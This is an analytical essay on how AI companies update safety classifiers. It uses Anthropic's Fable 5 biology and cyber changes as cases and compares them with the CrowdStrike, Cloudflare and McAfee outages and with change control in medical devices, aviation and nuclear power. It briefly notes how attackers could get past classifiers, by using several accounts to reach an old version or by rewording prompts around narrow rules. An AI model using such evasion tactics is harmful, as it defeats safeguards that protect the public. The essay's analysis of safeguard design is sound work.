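Suppose the launch classifier produced 100 biology fallbacks, 80 on elementary questions and 20 on research that Anthropic still redirects. Cutting the first group by 85% leaves 12, so 32 fallbacks remain and the total falls by only 68%. Both descriptions can be right if research questions were a very small share of the total, or if their fallbacks also fell steeply. People who run schools or laboratories would want to know which of these happened.

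Anthropic said the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content but published nothing else about its recall. It also didn't describe the mix of requests behind the 85% reduction. An outsider could easily check part of the claim by asking seconds0's 15 questions again. If the reduction applied equally to high-school biology, the classifier would now block about two of them instead of all 15.

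### Fable 5.1 in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with new cyber safeguards and a rule that lets users look for software vulnerabilities. Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, and searching for flaws in compiled programs still trigger a fallback.

Before launch, Anthropic tested how well the safeguards resisted attack, commissioned tests from two outside organisations and had the security company Gray Swan run automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That result is little evidence of whether the new classifier misses ordinary harmful requests more often than the old one.

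The advertised 60% improvement is also defined in two ways. In one passage, the safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. In another, Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which would include correct interventions. MacRumors (2026) combined the two and told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer false positives.

If both figures are exact, correct interventions must also have fallen by 60%. If correct interventions had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by less. In the imaginary classifier from the first section, about eleven of every twelve flags are mistakes, so removing 60% of the mistakes would reduce all flags by 55%. That is close to "around 60%", so the figures may reflect a real gain in precision. But the new rule also stops some interventions that used to be correct, and Anthropic doesn't say how many.

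The 60% cut is relative to "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the classifier of 30 June or a later version of it. That classifier made more mistakes than the one used at launch. If it had multiplied interventions by 2.5, a 60% cut would only return them to the launch level. Anthropic hasn't published the intervention rate at launch or in September, so users can't tell whether the September safeguards interrupt them less than the original ones did.

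The new classifier also arrived with a new model, whose replies it scores, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8%. Some of the gap may be chance, but Anthropic acknowledges that interventions by the safeguards probably lowered Fable's benchmark scores.

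Future updates may be harder to measure. From September, eligible business customers could use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic plans to replace this arrangement with one where customers store the data on their own systems and, by default, do any human review themselves. This gives customers more privacy but leaves Anthropic with fewer requests on which to compare two versions of a classifier.

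### What the announcements reported

None of these announcements gives recall before and after the change. The table shows what the companies published instead.

| Change | About harmless requests | About harmful requests | Results by group | Schedule for releasing the classifier in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Rerouting expected for a "very small portion" of traffic | Recall on one set of difficult cases | None | None, though OpenAI held back full access through its programming interface |
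| Fable 5, 9 June | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | Tests of resistance to jailbreaks | None | None |
| Fable 5, 30 June | More flags on coding, no rate | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases | None | None |
| Fable 5, 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | "Would still generally trigger" | None | None |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions | No critical-severity jailbreak found | An average for Claude Code only | None |

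The companies may have run shadow deployments or released these changes in stages without announcing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a month-long shadow deployment that Anthropic ran the previous winter, so Anthropic was able to run one. A company has some reason not to publish recall figures, because exact figures for each kind of attack would show attackers which kinds are most likely to get through. That reason doesn't apply to false positive rates by language, profession or product.

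Anthropic announced a gradual release for one change in Fable 5.1, though the change wasn't to a classifier. To make distillation harder, it stopped new accounts on its programming interface from keeping the record of Claude's reasoning when they edit its earlier messages. Existing accounts keep the old behaviour until future models arrive, because the change will affect a small number of customers' own software. Starting with new accounts avoids disrupting existing customers, but it would be a poor way to test a classifier, because new customers may use the service differently. Anthropic also gave subscribers access to Fable 5 in stages at launch, but its stated concern was unpredictable demand.

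### The argument for launching strict

Anthropic justifies its broad biology classifier by arguing that blocking legitimate research is a less serious mistake than helping someone develop a biological weapon. It assessed that Fable 5 could give such a person help they couldn't find anywhere else. They can disguise weapons work as ordinary research because the methods overlap. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for a classifier that could tell the two apart would have kept the model from everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. OpenAI likewise describes its cyber monitoring as a precaution.

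The timing broadly supports Anthropic's claim that waiting would have meant a delay of weeks or months. The narrower biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch, although Fable 5 was suspended for about two and a half weeks of that time, which may have slowed the work.

Another reason for launching with a strict classifier is that wrong blocks are much easier to notice than missed harm. A company will probably learn within days if its classifier is too strict at launch, but it may never find out if the classifier is too lenient.

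Critics object that the burden falls on particular groups of users. Silicon Canals says the reasoning may be defensible in principle, but notes that Anthropic had marketed Fable 5 as state of the art for scientific research. seconds0 judged tutoring and coursework help in the affected subjects largely unusable. Vaughan similarly complains that the security professionals who most need help with defence are the most likely to lose it because of OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

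They are right about who bore the burden. But a biology student who fell back to Opus 4.8 in June still had Anthropic's next most capable model, so the launch mostly withheld an improvement rather than removing help the student already had. The 30 June classifier is harder to defend in this way because programmers lost answers that Fable 5 had given them earlier that month.

Launching with a strict classifier also postpones the difficult measurement of how much harm gets through once the company loosens it. For the August and September changes, Anthropic published precise-looking figures for the benefit to users but only general assurances about the harm that might now get through. Its argument for the June blocks is stronger than its evidence for removing them, at least for anyone who can't see the internal tests.

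Professional researchers had to wait longer than students. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers and companies to join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks". Twelve weeks later, it had enrolled the first participants but still hadn't opened the programme to scientists generally.

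## Urgent detection updates in security software

Security software companies were sending new detection rules to all their customers at once long before AI companies had classifiers to update. They release these rules quickly because attackers may already be using the methods the rules detect. Some of these updates have failed badly, and the companies have explained how.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

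CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, the software installed on the customer's machine, receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contain program code and machine-learning models. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends files of patterns, which the sensor compares with activity on the machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes different release processes for sensor versions and pattern files. A new sensor version went to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. A pattern file only had to pass an automatic check by a program called the Content Validator. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a congressional hearing in September 2024 that the file then went to all customers in one session. The company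 released 10 to 12 of these files a day, according to the hearing transcript (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave the sensor a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature through which programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the later crash to this addition, whose definition listed 21 inputs while the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first four sets of patterns had a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

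| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases the sensor version with the mismatch |
| 5 March | The new feature passes a stress test, and the first patterns for it go to customers |
| 8 to 24 April | Three more sets of patterns work as expected |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | Two more sets go out, and machines start to crash |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty file |
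| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces an automated repair |
| 29 July | About 99% of Windows sensors are online again |

One of the two sets released on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st place. The Content Validator also expected 21 inputs, so it approved the set. The sensor then looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read past the end of the list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine.

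The faulty file was available for 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. Withdrawing the file prevented further crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed, which technicians at first had to fix by hand. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

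CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also changed the validator and began testing every new set of patterns, rather than only the first set of each type. Meyers (2024) told the committee in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that pattern files now go out in stages. Customers can take them early, at general release or later, or refuse them.

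Staged release would probably have helped more than any other remedy, because this fault would have appeared on the first machines to receive the file. Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, had already started releasing updates incrementally after one of its updates crashed customers' machines in 2007. But The Record reports that Meyers did not believe it was standard in the industry to treat pattern files as code, as CrowdStrike now does.

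### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic to its customers' websites and filters out attacks. One filter is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program (a bot). Every few minutes, Cloudflare generates a new file listing the request traits, called features, that the model uses. It sends the file to its whole network so the model can keep up with attackers who change their methods.

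This file caused an outage on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had changed the access permissions on a database, which caused the query that built the file to return duplicate features. The duplicates pushed the file over a limit of 200 features in the proxy, the software that passes requests on to websites. The newer version of the proxy failed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots blocked human visitors too.

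The report gives two start times for the errors, 11:20 and 11:28 UTC, and most traffic recovered at 14:30. A staged rollout made the fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare was gradually introducing the new permissions across the database, so every five minutes the query produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on where it ran. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. The staging also did little to protect customers, because each bad file still went to every machine.

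The second outage came while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a critical vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Engineers began raising the amount of each request that the company's firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and they made this change in stages (Cloudflare, 2025). But an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so on 5 December they switched the tool off through a system that changes settings on every server within seconds. On the older proxy, this triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. For 25 minutes, the sites of customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors.

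After the November outage, Cloudflare had planned to release settings in stages, with checks on the network's health, but had not finished the work. It also planned to make its software respond to a faulty settings file by using a known good state or letting traffic through without a score.

### McAfee and the Windows system file

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update, DAT 5958, with a new rule for detecting the virus W32/Wecorl.a. The rule also matched svchost.exe, a normal part of Windows. When the antivirus program tried to remove the file, machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. US-CERT (2010), the US government's computer emergency team, linked the false positive to Windows XP with Service Pack 3. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reported that it apparently also required a scan setting that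 was off by default.

McAfee released the file at 6 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement in Krebs on Security (2010). When it made the statement about five hours later, it had already removed the file from its download servers for corporate users. Many organisations used a central McAfee program to distribute updates to all their machines. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, that program appears to have spread the bad file faster, and it couldn't undo the damage because the affected machines were offline.

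McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010). Jason (2010), in *Follow-up*, describes a question session with a McAfee engineer, who said another engineer had altered the test environment to match one government customer's computers and had not restored it, so the tests missed the conflict with Windows XP. This account is second-hand but agrees with the company's statement.

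McAfee first estimated that the fault had hit less than 0.5% of its business accounts. CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap* reported that the company changed this to "a small percentage" after customers objected. One customer said that more than 400 of the 850 users at his site had lost the use of their computers. A fault that affects a small share of accounts can still disable many computers at one site, because an organisation often installs the same version of Windows, with the same settings, on all its machines.

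IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions outside guesses that the false positive affected up to 300,000 machines, which is 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed to protect. It also cites an estimate that each machine needed 30 minutes of manual work. At that rate, repairing 300,000 machines would have taken 150,000 hours.

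McAfee promised extra tests for updates that affect critical system files and a list of legitimate system files to prevent similar false positives. According to Jason, the company also realised that it had no quick way to withdraw a bad file.

### Crashes and wrong verdicts

Only some of these failures resemble a typical mistake by an AI classifier.

| Incident | Failure | Did the faulty change respond to a known attack? |
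|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Crash | No, it collected data on possible new techniques |
| Cloudflare, 18 November, newer proxy | Crash | No, it changed database permissions |
| Cloudflare, 18 November, older proxy | Wrong verdicts | No, it was the same change |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | Crash | Only indirectly, since it switched off a test tool |
| McAfee, 2010 | Wrong verdicts | Yes, it added detection of a virus |

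A classifier that wrongly flags a biology student is more like McAfee's detector, which ran normally but gave the wrong answer, than like the crashes. Cloudflare's older proxy is a weaker parallel because it gave every request the same score. The crashes are more like a classifier that returns no answer.

Staging catches crashes much more easily than wrong verdicts. If every machine that loads a file crashes, ten test machines are more than enough. If a wrong verdict affects one machine in 200, a random group of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none of the affected machines. For a group of 1,000, the chance is about 0.7%. The CrowdStrike outage is therefore strong evidence that companies should stage updates, but we can learn little from it about how many classifier errors staging would catch.

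### When speed is worth the risk

Meyers describes security as a contest of speed in which the defender has to observe a threat, decide what to do and act before the attacker does. Cloudflare gives a similar reason for updating its feature file so often. If a company knows how to stop an attack but gives the update to only 1% of its customers, the other 99% remain exposed. eWeek's *Time for the Anti-virus Business to Talk Testing* says that providing protection as soon as possible conflicts directly with testing it first. Swalwell objected at the hearing that even the best security product is no use if it disables the customer's computer.

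The disagreement can be written as a comparison. Staging an update is worthwhile if:

harm averted per hour × hours of delay < probability of a fault × extra cost of meeting it at full exposure

The harm averted per hour is what the update would prevent if everyone had it. A staged release protects some customers early, so each hour of delay counts only for the share still waiting. If 1% of machines get an update for two hours, then 10% for another two hours, and then all of them:

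delay = 0.99 × 2 + 0.90 × 2 = 3.78 hours

CrowdStrike's record allows a rough estimate of the other side. Eleven updates a day is about 4,000 a year. Meyers said that there had been no such incident in the previous decade, which suggests about one serious fault in 40,000 updates if the company released them at the same rate throughout. Suppose a first stage would have caught the fault while only 1% of machines had the file, and so avoided 99% of the $5.4 billion loss. The expected saving from staging any one update is then:

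$5.35 billion ÷ 40,000 ≈ $134,000

That is about $35,000 an hour over 3.78 hours. On these assumptions, CrowdStrike should stage any update that prevents less than $35,000 of harm an hour and immediately release any that prevents more. The table shows how much this threshold depends on the fault rate.

| Serious faults | Expected saving from staging one update | Harm averted per hour at which the two sides are equal |
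|---|---|---|
| One in 40,000 updates | $134,000 | $35,000 |
| One in 4,000 updates | $1.34 million | $354,000 |
| One in 400 updates | $13.4 million | $3.5 million |

Suppose, to use invented figures, that attackers break into two customers' networks every hour, each break-in costs $100,000, and the update would stop them all. The delay would then cost $200,000 an hour for 3.78 hours, or $756,000. Immediate release is better if one update in 40,000 has a fault, but staging is better if one in 4,000 does.

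Companies seldom know the fault rate that precisely. A single serious fault in 40,000 updates is consistent with a true rate from about one in 7,000 to one in 1.6 million. The average also includes routine updates, and engineers may make more mistakes when they write a rule in a hurry. The harm from a fault is uncertain too, since most faults would do far less damage than the CrowdStrike outage and a short first stage would miss some of them.

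The harm averted per hour is usually the hardest to estimate. When a company releases a rule, it may not know how many attackers use the method or how soon they would switch to another. In 2010, Jason asked for a helpful figure, the number of detections across an organisation that came from the latest update. If a company kept this count for each update, it could see how often the first few hours had mattered.

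Some cases are easy to judge even without good estimates. CrowdStrike's July update collected data on techniques that attackers might be using, so a few hours' delay would have done very little harm. Cloudflare had no urgent need to switch off its test tool. Both companies sent these changes to everyone quickly because they always released that type of change that way. It would be safer to stage every change by default and let a named person approve an exception after identifying the attack and estimating the harm from waiting.

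### Reducing the delay and the risk

Very short stages still provide most of staging's protection against crashes. An automated test detected Cloudflare's November outage within 3 to 11 minutes, depending on which start time is right, and automated alerts caught the December outage in three minutes. Two ten-minute stages, at 1% and 10%, would reduce the delay in the example from 3.78 hours to about 0.32 hours. Staging would then be worthwhile for updates that avert up to about $424,000 of harm an hour, assuming the first stage still catches the fault.

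This works only if software stops the rollout automatically. In December, Cloudflare's engineers took 21 minutes after the alert to reverse the change, and both short stages would have ended by then. Ten minutes may also be too short to discover a wrong verdict. The main thread on McAfee's forum about the svchost.exe problem began at 9:54 a.m., 54 minutes after the release if that time is Eastern. Ten minutes at 1% of traffic would reveal the large classifier fault in the earlier rollout example, but not the subtle one.

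Another option is a short shadow run. The company sends the new rule to everyone immediately but doesn't act on what it flags for the first hour. Cloudflare evaluates new firewall rules this way in its internal logging system before making them available to customers. McAfee would probably have found its mistake quickly this way, because the rule would have flagged the same Windows file as a virus on thousands of machines. The disadvantage is that the attack still works during that hour.

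A shadow run offers no protection against a crash. CrowdStrike's July update was meant to collect data, and it crashed millions of machines anyway.

A narrow rule limits which decisions can change. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) records an emergency firewall rule that the company deployed on 2 December against the React vulnerability. An AI company could similarly add a small rule against one jailbreak without changing its main classifier. The rule could only add flags, so engineers could run it on stored traffic and list every decision it would change. If it caused problems, they could remove it without affecting anything else. Retraining, which Anthropic chose for its cyber classifier of 30 June 2026, can change decisions on unrelated requests.

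A rule aimed at one threat may still match too much, as McAfee's rule for a single virus did. If a rule is narrow enough to avoid this, an attacker may get past it by rewording the prompt, so it may give the company only a few days to test a broader update properly.

Emergency rules can also have an expiry date. Trellix's *Working with EXTRA.DAT files*, an undated support page for McAfee's old VirusScan products, describes small files that detect a newly discovered virus until the next regular update covers it. They disable themselves after five days. An AI company that lowers a threshold in an emergency could likewise set it to return to its old value after a week unless someone renews the change.

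The expiry date limits the number of days in the exposure formula and prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent by neglect. But if the company misses the deadline, the attack works again. An expiry date also does not reduce the harm from a fault that causes most of its damage in the first hour, as CrowdStrike's did.

If a company decides it can't wait at all, it can still compare the old and new versions during the first day after release and roll back if there are too many false positives. It should set the limit on false positives beforehand, because people will be reluctant to withdraw a fix for a known attack. Measuring after release can't prevent the first day's errors, so it suits an update that sends requests to a weaker model much better than one that bans accounts.

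### How well the comparison fits AI classifiers

Some causes of the CrowdStrike failure could also affect AI safety classifiers. CrowdStrike released code in stages but exempted pattern files because they were only data. An AI company would make the same mistake if it released new weights in stages but changed a threshold for everyone at once. CrowdStrike's validator failed because it was built on the same wrong assumption as the file it was checking. A test set can have the same weakness if the company writes it from the same policy text as the classifier's training data, because anything missing from the text will be missing from both.

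Recovering from a faulty update is easier for an AI company because its classifier runs on servers that the company controls. Restoring the old version takes effect for all users, and nobody has to repair their computer. This reduces the harm from a fault that reaches every user and makes a fast release easier to justify. But a classifier error can go unnoticed for weeks, unlike a crash, which is obvious within minutes.

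AI companies also have more difficulty checking their updates against known harmless cases. McAfee could compile a list of legitimate Windows files and test each new rule against it. An AI company can keep a collection of ordinary requests that every version must allow, but it cannot include every harmless question people will ask.

Security software and AI companies differ most in how they can stage a release. CrowdStrike can let customers delay an update because a customer who waits mainly puts its own machines at risk. Meyers confirmed that the company can't override a customer's choice to delay, even for a serious threat. Delaying protects customers from a faulty update only if others install it first. When McAfee recommended delaying updates so that other customers would encounter any fault first, Jason asked what would happen if everybody delayed.

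An AI company can assign accounts to the new version at random, so it doesn't need volunteers. It can't let users choose their version, because attackers would choose the old one.

Partial coverage also gives less protection with an AI classifier than with security software. An update that has reached half of CrowdStrike's customers protects that half, but when half of an AI company's accounts have a new classifier, an attacker with five accounts has a 97% chance that at least one still has the old version. The new classifier may therefore prevent little harm from determined attackers until nearly every account has it. If a rollout spends one day at 25% and one at 50% before reaching everyone, it delays protection for a security company's customers by an average of 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25 days, but for an AI company facing such attackers the delay is close to two full days.

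## Change control in medical devices, aviation and nuclear power, and what AI rules require

Manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants also change products that regulators have already approved. They would put off useful repairs if every change needed a new review, but without any reviews a product could end up very different from the one the regulator examined. Each field therefore has written rules about which changes need a review and who carries it out.

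### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device usually needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That is a slow way to handle software that a manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers apply for future changes in advance with a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain:

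- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer then decides whether each update has passed the agreed tests and can release those that pass without asking the FDA again. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application, according to the law-firm summary *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* on Mondaq.

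The manufacturer has to define what counts as a pass before it runs the tests. The FDA calls these "pre-defined acceptance criteria" in slides on a related 2024 draft. Under the December 2024 version of the AI guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the device should also stay safe and effective across all the populations it is meant for, not just on average. If an update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and keeps the old version. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an update and monitor the device afterwards.

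In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms while catching at least as many real emergencies. If a new version did this, the manufacturer could release it under the plan without another FDA review. If the new version could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and the manufacturer wanted to advertise that, the FDA would have to review the new claim.

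A plan like this for Anthropic's August biology update would have required a recall figure as well as the 85% reduction in fallbacks.

According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the FDA wrote in its 2024 draft guidance for all devices that a change control plan should include "only a few, specific modifications", so a manufacturer can't use one to get advance approval for changes it hasn't specified.

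### Aircraft software: tracing what a change can affect

The US body RTCA published DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as a way to show that software meets the agency's rules. The amount of testing it requires depends on the software's level, which reflects the worst effect a failure could have and runs from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).

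Any change to approved aircraft software triggers a change impact analysis. Engineers trace which requirements, data, timings and other parts of the program the change could affect, and they retest all of those, not just the lines they edited. They also check the change against the aircraft's safety assessment, because a change may make a failure more dangerous and move the software to a stricter level.

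The manufacturer does the analysis, and the FAA or its delegates approve changes that could significantly affect safety. After release, the manufacturer keeps a record of faults and of exactly what went into each version, so engineers can reconstruct any version.

DO-178C also covers settings in data files that change how a program behaves without changing its code. Engineers have to test such a file as strictly as the program that uses it. They can test a new file separately from the program only if they have already shown that the program handles every permitted value correctly and they can verify all the behaviour that the file produces.

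A classifier's threshold is a setting of this kind, and it would fail the last condition. An engineer can show that the software accepts any threshold from 0 to 1, but can't verify the decision on every request people might send. For new weights, the impact analysis would be short and not very helpful, because every decision depends on the weights and the engineer would have to retest everything.

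### Nuclear plants: eight criteria for asking first

A US nuclear plant's licence depends on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and calculates what would happen in various accidents. The rule 10 CFR 50.59, available as eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the plant's operator change the equipment or procedures in that report without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided two conditions hold. The change must not require an amendment to the licence's technical specifications, and it must not meet any of eight criteria. The operator has to get a licence amendment first if the change would:

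- cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often an accident happens, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how serious the consequences of either would be (four criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

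The operator applies these criteria itself and must record why the change doesn't meet any of them. It sends the NRC a summary of its changes and evaluations at least every 24 months. It keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, so an inspector can check a decision decades later.

The last criterion would be useful for classifiers because an AI company can make a classifier look better by changing the definition of a false positive, just as an operator can make a plant look safer by changing the calculation. Under a similar rule, a new definition would trigger a review unless it gave cautious or essentially unchanged results.

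The word "minimal" is a compromise. Before the NRC revised the rule in 1999, operators had to ask whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", and even a very small increase in risk could count as one. NRC staff proposed dropping that term and allowing minimal increases in risk (NRC, 1999).

Allowing small increases creates a risk that they will add up. NEI 96-07, an industry guide that the NRC has endorsed, treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose as minimal if, among other conditions, it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current figure and the legal limit. The operator calculates each gap from the updated safety report, which already includes earlier changes. After n changes that each use the full 10%:

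share of the original gap left = 0.9ⁿ

Ten such changes leave about 35% of the gap. If an AI company applied the same rule to missed harmful requests and updated its classifier every week, less than 1% of the gap could remain after a year, even though every update had passed. The company should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed baseline.

### How the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

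Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

At first, MCAS worked only at high speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the plane, test pilots found that it handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

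Boeing had classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a less serious rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Under that rating, Boeing didn't have to give MCAS a backup sensor. The plane had two sensors to measure the angle of the airflow, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

After Boeing raised the limit, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and its classification stayed the same, according to a footnote in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. But Boeing's tests simulated only the stabilizer's movement, not the failure of a sensor. A faulty sensor would also have set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator therefore had a much easier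 problem to diagnose than the crews on the later flights.

AirlineRatings, summarising the Indonesian accident report, adds that Boeing didn't test repeated activations, or the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, in a flight simulator. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had assessed MCAS at its maximum authority, which is hard to reconcile with the report unless they did so only at higher speeds. On either account, Boeing never tested the combination that later occurred, a faulty sensor repeatedly activating MCAS.

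The safety documents also fell behind the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by aviation experts that the FAA convened, found that the system safety assessment and the hazard assessment were "not consistently updated" as MCAS changed.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

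Investigators and Boeing disagree about how well the company informed the FAA. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported that Boeing had submitted no certification documents on the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld MAX Data* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who approve pilot training said they didn't. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions". Both accounts can be true if the information didn't reach the people who needed it to judge the hazard.

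About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official didn't know about the redesign and agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it.

A classifier company could make the same mistake with an ordinary setting. Suppose it accepts 50,000 wrong flags a day because each one only sends a request to a weaker model. Later, an engineer changes a setting so that three flags suspend an account for seven days. The classifier's scores, threshold and test results stay the same, but the argument for accepting its errors no longer holds, because three wrong flags can now lock a developer out for a week.

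Repetition can cause the same problem with safety classifiers as it did with MCAS. A programming agent might automatically retry a blocked request and collect three flags within seconds. A test that sent each request only once wouldn't reveal this problem.

Before Boeing returned the 737 MAX to service, it prepared a safety assessment that covered the aircraft and its systems together. An FAA advisory board accepted it, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022). An equivalent assessment for a classifier would cover its accuracy, the software that counts flags, and the action that follows a flag.

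### A predetermined plan for a threshold change

A new threshold is probably the classifier change best suited to advance approval. Moving only the threshold can change decisions only on requests whose scores lie between the old value and the new one. A company can examine that band of scores once and know roughly what any threshold within it would do. Retraining gives every request a new score, so the decisions that change are not confined to such a band.

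Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier gives each a score from 0 to 1 and flags those at or above 0.80. From logged scores and labelled samples, the company estimates these results for other thresholds. (The figures are invented.)

| Threshold | Flags per day | Harmful requests caught | Recall | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
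| 0.70 | 90,000 | 970 | 97.0% | 89,030 |
| 0.75 | 65,000 | 962 | 96.2% | 64,038 |
| 0.80 (current) | 50,000 | 950 | 95.0% | 49,050 |
| 0.85 | 40,000 | 940 | 94.0% | 39,060 |
| 0.90 | 32,000 | 900 | 90.0% | 31,100 |

If the company wants an estimated recall of at least 94% and no more than 65,000 false positives a day, the threshold can move between 0.75 and 0.85. A plan for raising it to 0.85 could then be:

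- **Allowed change.** Engineers may set any threshold from 0.75 to 0.85. The weights, the policy text, the protected model and the action after a flag all stay the same.
- **Labelled sample.** Reviewers judge 6,000 random requests with scores between 0.80 and 0.85. The change goes ahead only if no more than 10 are harmful.
- **Known attacks.** The company runs its stored attacks at both thresholds. The change fails if recall falls by more than one percentage point or if any method of attack that the classifier used to catch now usually gets through.
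- **Stopping limits.** At 1% of traffic, the new threshold should produce about 400 flags a day instead of 500. Software stops the rollout if the daily count is below 340 or above 460, or if the classifier fails to return a score for more than one request in 1,000.
- **Failure.** The threshold returns to 0.80, and engineers have to explain the failure before they try again.

The limit of 10 harmful requests is based on the size of the band, which is 10,000 requests a day. Finding 10 in a sample of 6,000 is consistent with up to about 28 in the whole band, so the company can be fairly confident that the change will add fewer than 30 misses a day. If the whole band contains 10, as in the table, the change will pass about 96% of the time. With a sample of only 3,000, the company would have to lower the limit to three for the same protection, and it would reject this acceptable change about a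 third of the time.

The company also has to accept some uncertainty. Recall in the table is 94% after the change, but if a sample only just passes, true recall could be as low as about 92%. If that would be unacceptable, the company needs a narrower range or more labels.

The stopping limits are three standard errors from the expected 400 flags. A company with large automated customers would need wider ones.

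The threshold's permitted range should be fixed in advance. If it were defined as 0.05 either side of the current value, two permitted increases would raise the threshold to 0.90 and cut recall to 90%.

The plan should also lapse when the company updates the protected model, because a probe's false positive rate can then change sharply even if the threshold stays the same, as Shire and Kim found. Traffic also changes, so the company would have to remeasure the band every few months.

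The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that aircraft manufacturers have a safety group that is independent of the designers and has the authority to influence the design. An AI company could have such a group approve the plan for changes and leave each change the plan permits to the engineers.

### What the AI rules and company frameworks require

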